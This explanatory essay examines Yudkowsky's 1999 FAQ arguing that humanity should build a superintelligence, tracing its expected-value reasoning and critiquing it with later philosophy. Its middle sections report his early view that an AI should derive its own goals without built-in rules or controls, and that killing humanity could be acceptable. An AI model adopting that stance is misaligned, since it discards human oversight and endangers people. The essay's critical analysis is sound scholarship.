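# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1999 "Meaning of Life FAQ" and its case for building superintelligence

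## The document, its readers and the writings around it

*Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) is a web document by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He argued that people do not know what is worth doing, that a superintelligence could find out, and that people should therefore create one. He meant a mind far better than any human at reasoning and achieving goals. Yudkowsky was nineteen when he put the FAQ online. He gave up this view within a few years, and is now much better known for warning that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

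### Yudkowsky and the Singularity

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was self-taught. He did much of his arguing on the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. His main idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading, on page 47, that the creation of minds greater than ours would bring history to "a kind of singularity". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life". By June 1999, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he was calling it his "lifegoal" to build a self-improving AI.

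Vinge had set out the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from a computer, a large network that "wakes up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Once such minds drove progress, they would create still more intelligent ones, and each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge credited the mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" beginning with a machine that could design better machines. The word "singularity" refers to the point past which existing models of the world stop working. Yudkowsky generally used it for the event itself, the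 creation of smarter-than-human minds that go on to create still smarter ones.

Vinge forecast the Singularity but did not recommend it. He thought that if it was possible at all, competition between nations and firms would make it impossible to prevent. He also thought that neither confining a superhuman mind nor building rules into it would work. He considered human extinction a possible outcome, though not the most frightening one, and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. In the FAQ, Yudkowsky took this forecast, including the runaway growth in intelligence and the rough dates, and offered it to the general public as an answer to the question of what to live for.

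### Form and dates

The FAQ is written as a series of questions and answers. In *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life* (January 2002), Yudkowsky explained that he had written it for people without a technical background. He was sending it to a man who had asked a mailing list what the purpose of life was. Two days later he recommended it again to the same man, who had since asked why we don't all just die. By then Yudkowsky thought the FAQ was out of date but still a good place to start.

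The FAQ was published in 1999 and updated in 2000, according to the date line kept in a robotics blog's September 2002 repost. It was online by 16 June 1999, when Yudkowsky linked to it in his signature on the mailing-list message *Re: Nextropians* (1999). The same link was still in his signature that September, on *Re: Artilects & stuff*. The link pointed to a personal address at the mail-forwarding service Pobox. By 2002 the FAQ was on a domain named Sysopmind, and later on one bearing his surname.

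The "Meaning of Life FAQ" was part of a larger site, The Low Beyond, named after a region of the galaxy in one of Vinge's novels. Another introduction to the subject, *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, referred readers to that site for "more details than you can shake a stick at".

### The opening answer

The FAQ's first question is about humanity's place in the cosmos. Yudkowsky answered that it is "to become or create our successors", as it is for every other technology-using species. He thought hardly anyone would dispute that something smarter than human might evolve or be created in the next few million years. A reader who accepted this, he argued, "may as well accept" that, unless we blow ourselves up first, it will almost certainly happen within a lifetime, through direct alteration of the brain, brain-computer interfaces or AI.

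The jump from millions of years to a few decades is very large, and a reader could consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. Yudkowsky offered two reasons to accept the second as well.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments is about feedback. Intelligence produces technology, so if technology can raise intelligence, the improved minds will be better at making further improvements. He pointed to a long acceleration in human affairs, from the Neanderthals to the Cro-Magnons, from hunting to farming, and from clay tablets to the printing press to "Internet time". He attributed all of the recent acceleration to knowledge and culture, our "software". The brain, our "hardware", had stayed the same for fifty thousand years, but he expected that we would be able to change it too within a couple of decades. The first enhanced minds might then take only months or days to make the next.

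The history is suggestive, but by Yudkowsky's own account the brain did not change during most of it, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a mind redesigns itself. Whether the feedback loop runs away depends on how much each gain helps with the next. In the simplest case, one unit of added intelligence makes possible a further gain of *r* units, that gain makes possible a further *r*², and so on. The total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1, and otherwise grows without limit. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky had already discussed how an AI's intelligence, efficiency and raw computing power feed one another, and he allowed that the process could "bottleneck" when the gains in efficiency became too small. He also conceded that Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, could be right to doubt that AI would pass quickly from the human level to something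 drastically beyond it, though he guessed that any such stall would last ten years at most. The FAQ's passage on feedback describes the runaway growth but omits the bottlenecks.

The other consideration is computing power, which Yudkowsky said had doubled every two years for fifty-five years. He put the human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second and the reader's own computer at a hundred-millionth of that. IBM had announced a machine, Blue Gene, that was to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2005, a hundredth of his figure for the brain. His figures imply that the largest machines would match the brain around 2018, since a factor of a hundred is between six and seven doublings, or about thirteen years. A home computer would need nearly twenty-seven doublings and would get there in the early 2050s, so a young reader in 2000 could reasonably expect to see both.

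The estimate of the brain's computing power is the weak number. Vinge's essay describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the gap between those estimates represents more than forty years of progress. A fast enough computer is also not enough to make a mind, and Vinge expected the software to be the harder part and to involve many false starts. Yudkowsky later dropped this line of support, writing on his personal website that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the name for this regular doubling.

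Just before these arguments, the FAQ has an epigraph from Vinge, who predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The epigraph is the first two sentences of the abstract to the same essay, whose full title is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Yudkowsky left out the next two sentences, in which Vinge asked whether such progress can be avoided and, if it cannot, whether events can be guided "so that we may survive".

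The opening answer has a more basic gap. Feedback and faster computers are relevant to whether and how soon successors will come, but not to whether anyone should want them to. The word "role" suggests a purpose, which a forecast cannot supply. Yudkowsky's only hint of one here is the remark that "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them." The FAQ argues later that an unknown end can be a reason to build a superintelligence.

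### Readers

Many people found the document by asking a search engine a question. In *Compliments and Otherwise* (2000), a mailing-list post of 6 May, Yudkowsky collected what they and others had said about his site. A humour columnist who had asked Ask Jeeves, a search site that took questions in plain English, for the meaning of life marvelled that centuries of perplexity could fit into "a short, well organized document". The web publication FEED Daily had found the FAQ through AltaVista, another large search engine. Its writer considered the FAQ insipid and full of "tired Extropian tropes", and saw "something quite sinister" in a search engine offering such an answer, as if it were turning into the scheming AI of a William Gibson novel. FEED summarised the message as saying that people exist only to build more intelligent machines. This is close to the FAQ's opening answer, but it omits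 the "become" in Yudkowsky's phrase "become or create", which allowed that people might turn into their own successors. Vinge had named this as the best outcome one could ask for.

The letters Yudkowsky quoted range from "the most fascinating thing I have ever read in my life" to plain abuse. He chose them himself, and several are about the whole site, not just the FAQ. One correspondent raised a substantive objection, asking who Yudkowsky was to tell people that "improving" the universe is what really matters.

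The post also has the results of a web poll on the FAQ, which asked readers for their reaction and drew 378 votes.

| Reaction | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have read it | 114 | 30% |
| Knew the Meaning already, and this was not it | 75 | 20% |
| Bored | 57 | 15% |
| Found it too technical | 45 | 12% |
| Found it terribly depressing | 31 | 8% |
| Said it had changed their life | 28 | 7% |
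| Believed none of it | 16 | 4% |
| Satisfied that this was the real Meaning | 12 | 3% |

These percentages describe votes and do not measure shares of the readership, because the voters chose themselves. People who closed the page after a paragraph are probably missing, there is no count of visitors to compare with, and Yudkowsky did not mention any check on repeat voting. The options also overlap, since a reader could be glad to have read the page and believe none of it. A poll like this can show that certain reactions occurred, and a few were strong. Some readers said the FAQ had changed their life, and about as many said it had ruined their day. Only 12 votes went to the option that endorsed the answer, while 45 went to a complaint about technical language in a document for a non-technical audience.

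The FAQ still persuades an occasional reader. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky later founded, links to a copy on Google Docs and asks others who agree with the young Yudkowsky to get in touch. *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, by a reader who followed the same link, calls the old reasoning "very logical" and asks what has replaced it.

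### The other early writings

Yudkowsky reached the FAQ's conclusion before he wrote the FAQ. In November 1996, at seventeen, he announced his page "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He wrote the page to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, and it already contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement gives no argument for this goal. Three months later, in *Re: Boredom* (1997), he asked whether there was hope for the meaning of life and answered yes, but added that supporting this answer would require far too much unpublished material.

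Much of the material he then published was about engineering. In September 1998 he announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), as a half-finished "tome" on the design of a seed AI, meaning an AI built to understand and improve its own design until it becomes superintelligent. By May 2000 he had a new version, and in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) he declared that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." "Singularity Analysis", written for people who knew the issues, was his reply to More and others who had debated Vinge's idea in an online colloquium. Of these texts, its philosophy is the closest to the FAQ's. In it Yudkowsky supposed that an AI would at first act on interim goals, which a mind reasons its way to before it knows what is worth wanting for its own sake. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that he had a version of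 the scheme "for humans".

Yudkowsky proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) to have a seed AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected that weapons based on nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, might otherwise destroy humanity first. He planned to use open-source software, a commercial AI industry and a new non-profit institute. He warned that the plan was not for beginners and that he assumed readers already knew "why a Singularity is desirable". In April 1999 he set up a mailing list for people working towards the Singularity. Its charter, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), similarly ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and "Whether a future is desirable in principle".

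Yudkowsky gave his own reasons for building superintelligence in *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999), which he wrote to define a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he meant to stop this. He expected somebody to build either a superweapon or a superintelligence eventually, and thought it better that the superintelligence come first. He also wrote that humanity might be too young a species to know the ultimate grounds for its choices. The extended edition of the *Principles* was revised in April 2001 and includes later ideas, so it is uncertain evidence of what he thought in 1999. At least one passage is older, because he quoted a draft of it in *Dreams of Transcendence* in September 1999.

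Most of these motives appeal to something the reader already wants, such as staying alive or seeing an end to suffering, and Yudkowsky was content for Singularitarians to have any motive they liked. The FAQ was for people who did not know what to want. In its section on the meaning of life, which the LessWrong enthusiast quotes, Yudkowsky restated the question as "Why should I get up in the morning?" and said that an AI that began with no goals could reason its way to one. In *Dreams of Transcendence* he gave his own wish as "To serve the ultimate good", which he hoped would turn out to be endless growth for every human being. This wording reflects a belief in objective morality, the view that questions about what to do have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinions or wishes, though he did not claim to know those answers.

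## The argument, step by step

The core of the argument is in section 2.5 of the FAQ, where Yudkowsky set aside whether the universe has an ultimate purpose and looked for a reason to get up in the morning. He based his answer on an AI that starts with no goals and reasons its way to one. If such an AI is possible, a person who doubts every human goal can follow the same reasoning to the same goal.

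Yudkowsky argued this more tightly, and stated his assumptions, in two posts to the Extropians list on 3 December 1998 and 24 February 1999. The steps below come from those posts unless another text is named.

### A goal from nowhere

Yudkowsky had wanted such a derivation for at least two years. In December 1996 he defined the meaning of life as a "self-justifying goal", one worth reaching for its own sake and not because evolution urges it on us. Crossing a room does not qualify, because people do it for some further reason. He could not say what did qualify. In another post that month, he wrote that he had therefore settled on an "Interim Meaning", which was to "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

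A toy program that Yudkowsky posted in February 1997 illustrates the difficulty. Each goal in it has a value and a list of the goals that justify it. To value a subgoal, the program multiplies the value of each goal on its list by a weight and adds up the results. Reproduction has a value of 400 and embarrassment a value of −300. Dressing properly has a weight of 0.32 towards reproduction and −0.74 towards embarrassment, since it makes embarrassment less likely. Its value is therefore 400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350. The program derives this value from the 400 and the −300, which Yudkowsky typed in without deriving them from anything.

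He thought human desires were like those typed-in numbers. In a post of 2 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) called the human goal system a "legacy system" from hunter-gatherer days and accused a correspondent who put survival first of "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted a top-level goal that came from logic alone, and claimed to have one. He challenged anyone to find a shorter chain of logic that did not assume its own conclusion. Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member of the list, asked to see his chain of logic.

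Without the typed-in numbers, the toy program has nothing to multiply, and every subgoal gets a value of zero. The derivation has to produce a nonzero number that nobody typed in.

### How nihilism drops out

Yudkowsky (1998) answered Dubrovsky the next day, in three steps. Step 1 is the blank slate, with no supergoals and no initial values.

In Step 2 he divided the possibilities into two. Either at least one goal has nonzero value, which he called P, or every goal has zero value, which is not-P, or nihilism. Nobody knows the probability of P, so call it *u*. If nihilism is true, every act is worth zero. The expected value of an act *a* is its value under each hypothesis, multiplied by the probability of that hypothesis and summed:

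EV(*a*) = *u* × V(*a*) + (1 − *u*) × 0 = *u* × V(*a*)

Here V(*a*) is the value of act *a* if P is true. The same factor *u* multiplies every act's total, so as long as *u* is above zero, it cannot change which act has the highest total, and one can choose as if *u* were 1.

Suppose nihilism has a probability of 0.9 and objective value a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that, if there is objective value, building a superintelligence is worth 10 and not building one is worth 2. Building then has an expected value of 1.0 and not building 0.2. Other probabilities change the totals but leave the ranking alone:

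| Probability of nihilism | Building | Not building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Building leads by five to one in every row. Both totals fall to zero only when nihilism is completely certain, and then the argument favors neither option. Yudkowsky recognized this limit in "Singularity Analysis", where he gave the hypothesis that life is meaningless a "moderate probability" and wrote that he did not worry about it as long as the probability was below 100%. He expected that a superintelligence that became certain that life is meaningless would lose its interim goals and stop acting.

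The 10 and the 2 are invented, and swapping them would make the same arithmetic favor not building superintelligence. Step 2 shows only that a person may ignore nihilism when choosing, not what they should choose.

The February 1999 post has the same step in a more formal notation. Yudkowsky was writing to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had met the claim that an AI would generate its own goals with "What?!?" He defined the two hypotheses this way:

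- P: there exists a goal G whose value is not 0. Its probability is Unknown₁.
- Not-P: for all goals G, the value of G is 0. Its probability is 1 − Unknown₁.

The AI "forks", evaluating each choice once assuming that P is true and once assuming that P is false. All choices tie if P is false, so only the branch where P is true can affect the decision. This leaves the AI with a goal G about which it knows almost nothing. It does not know what state of the world G calls for, or what G's value is, except that the value is not zero. The value could be negative, in which case G is something to prevent.

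Yudkowsky insisted that the AI would "act as if" P were true, not "assume" it. An AI that gave nihilism a probability of 0.9 could still believe nihilism was probably true while making every decision as though it were false. The two possibilities cover every case only if a goal has the same value for everybody, and Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, soon objected that its value might differ from person to person.

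Yudkowsky made a looser version of this argument in the February 1997 post on boredom. He argued that if everything turned out to be meaningless, people could always give up later, but giving up early would be a mistake if something turned out to matter. He compared this with cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. A person can sensibly sign up without believing that it will work, as long as there is "even a 10% chance".

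### From an unknown goal to a superintelligence

Some actions are useful whatever the goal is. A courier who won't learn the destination until noon can still fill the tank at eleven. Yudkowsky's example in the February 1999 post was the general rule that thinking about a goal is a useful subgoal of it. An AI that applies this rule to an unknown goal G gets the goal "think about G", which has positive value even though the AI doesn't know what G is. He called the case trivial, but offered it to show that a mind with general knowledge and no initial goals would start to produce goals of its own, which are the interim goals in his argument.

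Step 3 of the December 1998 post concludes that creating a superintelligence is a subgoal with positive value. This depends on two claims about the physical world that Yudkowsky considered very probable but "too complex to be justified here". The first is that a superintelligence is the best way to find out the unknown values of goals, and the second is that it will try to give goals their correct values and act on them. He was more tentative when he summarised the argument in plain words. He thought a superintelligence could work out what life is for, "or at least, I don't see any way to figure it out without superintelligence", and that it would do what is right, or at least he could not see what else it would do.

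The conclusion's practical content comes entirely from these two statements, and the December post has no argument for either. Yudkowsky defended the claim about right action in "Singularity Analysis", where he held that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths survive a growth in intelligence better than lies do. A seed AI would redesign itself many times. A goal that its programmers had given it without reasons would have to survive every redesign, because nothing would bring it back once it was lost. If the AI lost a goal it had reached by reasoning, it could reach that goal again. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which the reasoned goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. Even without such a point, he was nearly certain that they would win. Once the AI was intelligent enough to know a true goal, it would act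 on that instead of its interim goals.

The same reasoning led him to oppose building fixed rules into an AI. His announcement of "Coding a Transhuman AI" lists a section on interim goal systems and another called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", after the rules that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. In the February 1999 post, Yudkowsky called goals of that sort "Arbitrary". He imagined an AI that knew its programmers had told it to make humans happy. It would work out how much that goal was worth, and its priorities would almost certainly differ slightly from theirs. He worried that even this small conflict might drive the AI insane. Programmers have to protect an arbitrary goal with special code and more code to monitor it, whereas he proposed to protect interim goals by explaining their purpose to the AI in increasing detail.

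On 6 December 1998, in another exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that programmers should build an AI "to seek out *correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". Bostrom doubted that superintelligence implies morality. Yudkowsky mainly feared what would happen if programmers tried to supply the morality themselves. He thought an error in the initial values would either cancel out as the AI grew or build up into a hell beyond human imagining. His example was an AI with an overly rigid definition of "human" that keeps people alive for trillions of years and forbids them any relief from boredom. He gave a 1% chance that controls on an AI could bring about a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

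He also conceded in this exchange that if superintelligent minds turned out not to be bound by morality, there would be "a REAL problem", and that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". This admission is serious because the argument recommends trying it, and humanity might not get a second attempt.

### What the argument assumes

In the December 1998 post, Yudkowsky listed two assumptions that he together called "Externalism." One is that morality is objective, with the same answers for every observer. He expected these answers to be as strange as quantum physics. The other is that "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He thought this distinguished his view from philosophies that try to prove a morality, because he believed one can only assign probabilities to moral claims.

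Objective morality in this sense is compatible with nihilism. Yudkowsky noted that the assumption "does not say anything about whether the correct value is nonzero". If every goal has a value of zero, that is also a fact that holds for all observers. Step 2 deals with this possibility.

Yudkowsky compared moral facts with physical ones. The post of 2 December likened choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination. In August 1999, in a message whose signature linked to the FAQ, he wrote that some goals are "true" and are there "even when nobody's looking". He thought any rational system would arrive at them, just as it would conclude that light travels at 186,000 miles a second. The comparison explains why he trusted a superintelligence to work out morality without being taught it, as it could work out the speed of light.

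His defence of the first assumption resembles Step 2. He argued that if there are no real moral answers, he can do whatever he wants and nobody can truly say he is wrong. He wants to behave as if there are real answers, so his behaviour is rational whether or not the assumption is true. This protects his own choice from criticism, but it gives a reader who wants something else no reason to make the same choice.

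Yudkowsky maintained that the two assumptions were only conditions for debating morality rationally, not part of the derivation. During 1999 he tried to make the derivation fully independent of them. On 25 February he argued that he could write an AI that would run without initial goals whether morality was objective, subjective or "flat", his word for nothing being better than anything else. A month later he announced that he had "decoupled" interim goals from objective morality. The AI needed to assume only that one of its options was "most correct", and he was content for the reader to take this as "most correct to the AI".

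That addition makes the claim about machines easier to accept, because the claim no longer depends on a disputed theory of ethics. It also weakens the FAQ's case to human readers. If the AI finds what is most correct to the AI, a person looking for a purpose in life still needs to know why that should matter to anyone but the AI.

### Why humans could not find the answer

Philosophers have long worked on what is worth doing, so a reader might wonder why the question needs a superintelligence rather than more philosophy. In the December 1998 post, Yudkowsky says only that he could see no way to answer it without one. He gave his fullest explanation in 2008, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he reconstructed from memory the thinking of a younger self he called "Eliezer1997". He warned that memory is fallible and that he could not bear to reread his old writings.

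Yudkowsky recalled starting from the familiar objection that logic alone cannot tell anyone what they ought to do, because any conclusion about what ought to be done needs a premise about what ought to be done. He had replied that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause and every real thing has to come from another real thing. Yet the world exists, and if existence somehow got started, perhaps "ought" could too.

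Yudkowsky counted three "hard problems": how conscious experience can arise from computation, how anything came to exist, and how to get to an "ought". He suspected that they were linked, because the felt quality of pleasure seemed one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself. Understanding morality might therefore first require understanding consciousness. He reasoned that the problems must be too hard for humans, because 2,500 years of philosophy had solved none of them. He thought the solutions could not be complicated, so they had to require concepts unavailable to a human brain. He also thought consciousness must involve new physics, probably related to quantum mechanics and perhaps to loops in time.

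Texts from the period support the main part of this memory. In February 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that making a self-justifying goal would first require solving two other problems, the First Cause and consciousness. He thought the First Cause, meaning whatever exists without a cause, was needed to make something that justifies itself. Consciousness was needed because, in his view, a goal requires a purpose, a purpose requires an agent, and an agent requires a point of view. The remark about pleasure is in "Singularity Analysis", where he called pleasure the most plausible candidate for an objective goal.

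In the early post, from 1997, Yudkowsky spoke of "engineering" a self-justifying goal rather than discovering one, unlike in the 2008 account. He wrote that the universe and conscious experience are plainly there to be explained, but he had nothing comparable to point to for his "hard problem of ethics". He put the chance of success at between 20% and 70%, depending on his mood. By August 1999 he was comparing true goals to the speed of light, which exists without anyone having to build it.

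The step from "hard" to "too hard for humans" is weak in any version of the argument. Philosophers have failed to answer the question for 2,500 years, which is some evidence that it is hard, but they may have failed because people have posed it badly rather than because it is beyond human reach. Their failure also doesn't show that a more intelligent mind would find an answer.

### If the superintelligence destroyed humanity

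In the 1996 post that included the Interim Meaning, Yudkowsky promised that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He took "Powers", a name for superintelligent minds, from Vinge's fiction. By September 1998, when he wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure that they would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought they might do it simply for efficiency, even if humans posed no threat.

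Yudkowsky accepted that the Singularity might kill humanity, but still favored pursuing it. Every earlier generation had died, he wrote, and it would be no greater tragedy if his own did too. He argued that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He saw no reason to put the choice off. If humanity died "giving birth to something greater", he wrote, that would give meaning to all the people who had died before. He added that "we might not die at all."

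Yudkowsky added that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as three probabilities varied between 0% and 90%: that life has meaning, that human life in particular has meaning, and that people would be upgraded or killed. This follows from his derivation, in which human survival matters only if it is part of the unknown goal. If it is, the superintelligence will find that out and protect people. He had already written in 1996 that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if human lives have none, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for atoms.

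In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled the reply as a dilemma for his critics. Someone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity is claiming either that this is right, which leaves no moral ground for complaint, or that nothing is right, in which case building the superintelligence cannot be wrong. Both branches assume that a superintelligence does what is right whenever something is right, so the dilemma does not answer a critic who doubts that.

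"Singularity Analysis" shows how little Yudkowsky thought anyone could predict. He reduced humanity's fate to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would still need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". If they valued humans and believed in forced upgrades, people would become superintelligent too. If they valued humans but let them choose, people would live in a simulated world until they were ready to grow up. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, said the arguments changed from month to month, and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" what superintelligences would want. He wrote that he did not need to know, because he had an interim goal system for humans.

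Yudkowsky had a separate argument for people who simply wanted to live. In the post of 2 December 1998, he claimed that a rapid Singularity was the best course even from humanity's point of view. As technology improved, it would take fewer resources to create a superintelligence or to destroy the world, until a single person with nanotechnology could do either. Restricting the technology to a small group would not help, because developing it would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. This argument is about which danger arrives first and does not depend on objective morality.

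Yudkowsky hoped for a much happier outcome than the one he was prepared to accept. In the September 1999 post "Dreams of Transcendence", he quoted from an unpublished work of his that described the "Grand Prize" of the Singularity. Endless physical pleasure and freedom from pain would not be enough, though he had no objection to a few thousand years of them. He wanted people to grow endlessly in mind, intelligence and strength of personality, unless they all set out together on some greater adventure that nobody can yet conceive of. He presented this only as a hope, and his argument does not make it any likelier than humans being used for spare atoms.

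## Where the argument holds and where it fails

### Cancellation

The step in which nihilism drops out of the calculation is the soundest part of Yudkowsky's argument, though it works for a more general reason than the one he gave. He took "life is meaningless" to mean that every outcome is worth zero. Any other constant would do as well. If every outcome is worth *c* when nihilism is true, the expected value of an act *a* is

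EV(*a*) = *u* × V(*a*) + (1 − *u*) × *c*

The last term is the same for every act, so the gap between two acts *a* and *b* is *u* × (V(*a*) − V(*b*)), which doesn't depend on *c*. In the earlier example, with nihilism at 0.9 and *c* at 0, building a superintelligence was worth 1.0 and not building one 0.2. With *c* at 100, the totals are 91.0 and 90.2. The gap is 0.8 both times, but the ratio falls from five to one to almost one to one, because it depends on where the scale starts.

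Yudkowsky noticed this himself in 2008, when he wrote that he had been thinking of utility "as a sort of stuff", an absolute amount of worth that an outcome contains. In decision theory, a utility scale only shows which outcomes are better and how the gaps between them compare, and its zero is as arbitrary as the zero of the Celsius scale. The cancellation still works despite the mistake, but his hypothesis P, that at least one goal has a nonzero value, is undermined. If every goal had a value of 100, P would be true but there would be no reason to pursue one goal over another, so he needed to ask whether some outcomes are better than others.

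In academic philosophy, Ross (2006) argued similarly in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* that a person may set nihilism aside when deciding what to do, however probable it is. Yudkowsky's zero combines two views that Ross distinguished. On a "uniform" theory, all options are equally good, and the arithmetic above applies. On nihilism, as Ross defined it, options have no value at all, so they are not even equally good. In his example, someone who can send a runaway trolley left or right gives some credence to a theory on which left is better and the rest to nihilism. The first theory provides a reason to send it left and nihilism provides no reason to send it right, so the reason to send it left is unopposed.

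MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, replied that Ross's principle, which this reasoning relies on, leads to circular recommendations. Suppose someone gives some credence to each of three theories about three options. The first theory ranks A above B, the second ranks B above C, the third ranks C above A, and none supports any other comparison. Ross's principle recommends A over B, because one theory ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. For the same reason, it recommends B over C and C over A.

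Ordinary expected value doesn't help, because nihilism in Ross's sense makes the whole sum undefined. The expected value of building becomes 0.1 × 10 plus 0.9 times an undefined value, and it would still be undefined if the probability of nihilism fell to one in a million. Yudkowsky avoided this only by treating the value of building under nihilism as zero.

One way to repair the calculation is to ask first what each theory permits and only then combine the answers. If nihilism is true, nothing forbids either option, so the choice depends on the theories that do assign the options different values. Yudkowsky's step then holds at any probability of nihilism below 100%, although a person who reasons this way may still end up back where they started after a series of separate choices. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) proposes another repair for theories that leave most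 options incomparable. The method fills in the missing values in every possible way, rescales each result so that its values are spread as widely as those of the rival theory, and recommends an option only if that option wins every time. It works in the book's example, where the theory with incomparable options has a probability of 0.01%. In Yudkowsky's choice between building and not building, with nihilism at 90%, it would recommend neither option, because some ways of filling in nihilism's missing values favor not building, and these carry nine times the weight of the rival theory.

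Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, argued that we have a practical reason to avoid believing in nihilism, even if the evidence for it is strong. People who sincerely believed that nothing matters would probably stop caring about most of what they now value, just as someone who decides that bird-watching is pointless usually gives it up. This would be no loss if nothing matters, but it could be a disaster if some things do. Kahane considered the objection that things might matter while our beliefs about them are badly wrong, in which case losing our concerns could be an improvement. He replied that, if anything matters, our value judgements are at least somewhat more likely to be roughly right than badly wrong.

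Yudkowsky could not use this reply, because he held that nobody knows what objective morality is. Someone who accepts Kahane's assumption already has some idea of what is good. That idea presumably includes people's lives, so from the start the risk of human extinction counts against building superintelligence.

### The hypothesis he left out

Kahane retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest had read Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and suggested that people use it to express concern and that one can always ask whose concern it is. The guest admitted he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis ended. Kahane does not think this settles the question, since the guest may have meant that nothing matters objectively, whatever anyone feels. But Yudkowsky's calculation leaves out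 the possibility Hare describes, that people's lives matter to them even if there is no objective value.

Under this hypothesis, building a superintelligence could be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted that such a mind might take people apart for spare atoms, and with no objective morality to discover, it could not learn that this was wrong. Suppose that building is then worth −100 and not building 0, and move 0.3 of the probability from nihilism to the new hypothesis:

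| Hypothesis | Probability | Building | Not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective value exists | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| No objective value, but lives matter to the people living them | 0.3 | −100 | 0 |
| Nihilism | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **−29** | **0.2** |

The ranking of the two options has flipped. Nihilism still cancels out, but the case Yudkowsky wanted to act on is no longer the only one left. With these values, the two options are equal when the new hypothesis has a probability of just 0.8%.

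The −100 is invented, like the 10 and the 2, and Yudkowsky could dispute it. A superintelligence might be very good for people even if there is no objective morality, and he thought that without one, nanotechnology might kill them. These points are reasonable, but they make the decision depend on a forecast of what a superintelligence would do to people, which he had claimed not to need.

*Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (Carlsmith, 2022) makes the same objection to philosophers who reason much as Yudkowsky did. They think that facts about what matters, if there are any, exist independently of minds and the natural world. They may doubt that such facts exist, but they act as though they do because they think nothing would matter otherwise. Carlsmith imagines an angel, Martha, who knows whether the facts exist and offers a deal. She will pay you a hundred dollars if they do, and burn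 you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if they don't. By these philosophers' reasoning, someone who is 99% confident in nihilism and gives the facts a 1% chance should accept, because the deal is worth one dollar in expectation and the burning counts for nothing if nihilism is true.

Few people would accept, and Carlsmith takes their reluctance as a sign that they think things might matter even in a purely natural world. He also suggests that they would care about the children even if nihilism were true. If nihilism is true, there are no facts about what anyone should want, so there is no fact that people should be indifferent.

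Carlsmith describes a court that hears a representative from each possible world. If the judge asks whether the deal *should* go ahead, the nihilist cannot object, because nothing in the nihilist's world should or should not happen. If the judge asks whether the representatives *want* it to go ahead, the nihilist objects strongly. A defender of the wager can answer that wanting something does not justify it, and that a decision is about what one should do. That answer is consistent for someone who only wants to do what is right, but it gives a reader of the FAQ much less reason to accept the wager if they also want to live, or want other people to.

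### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

The flipped ranking assumes that the 10 and the −100 are in the same units. Someone might hold that objective value matters more than value that depends on people's concerns. If it counts a hundred times as much, the first row of the table becomes 1,000 and 200. Building is then worth 100 − 30 = 70 and not building is worth 20, which restores Yudkowsky's ranking, as would any multiplier above 37.5.

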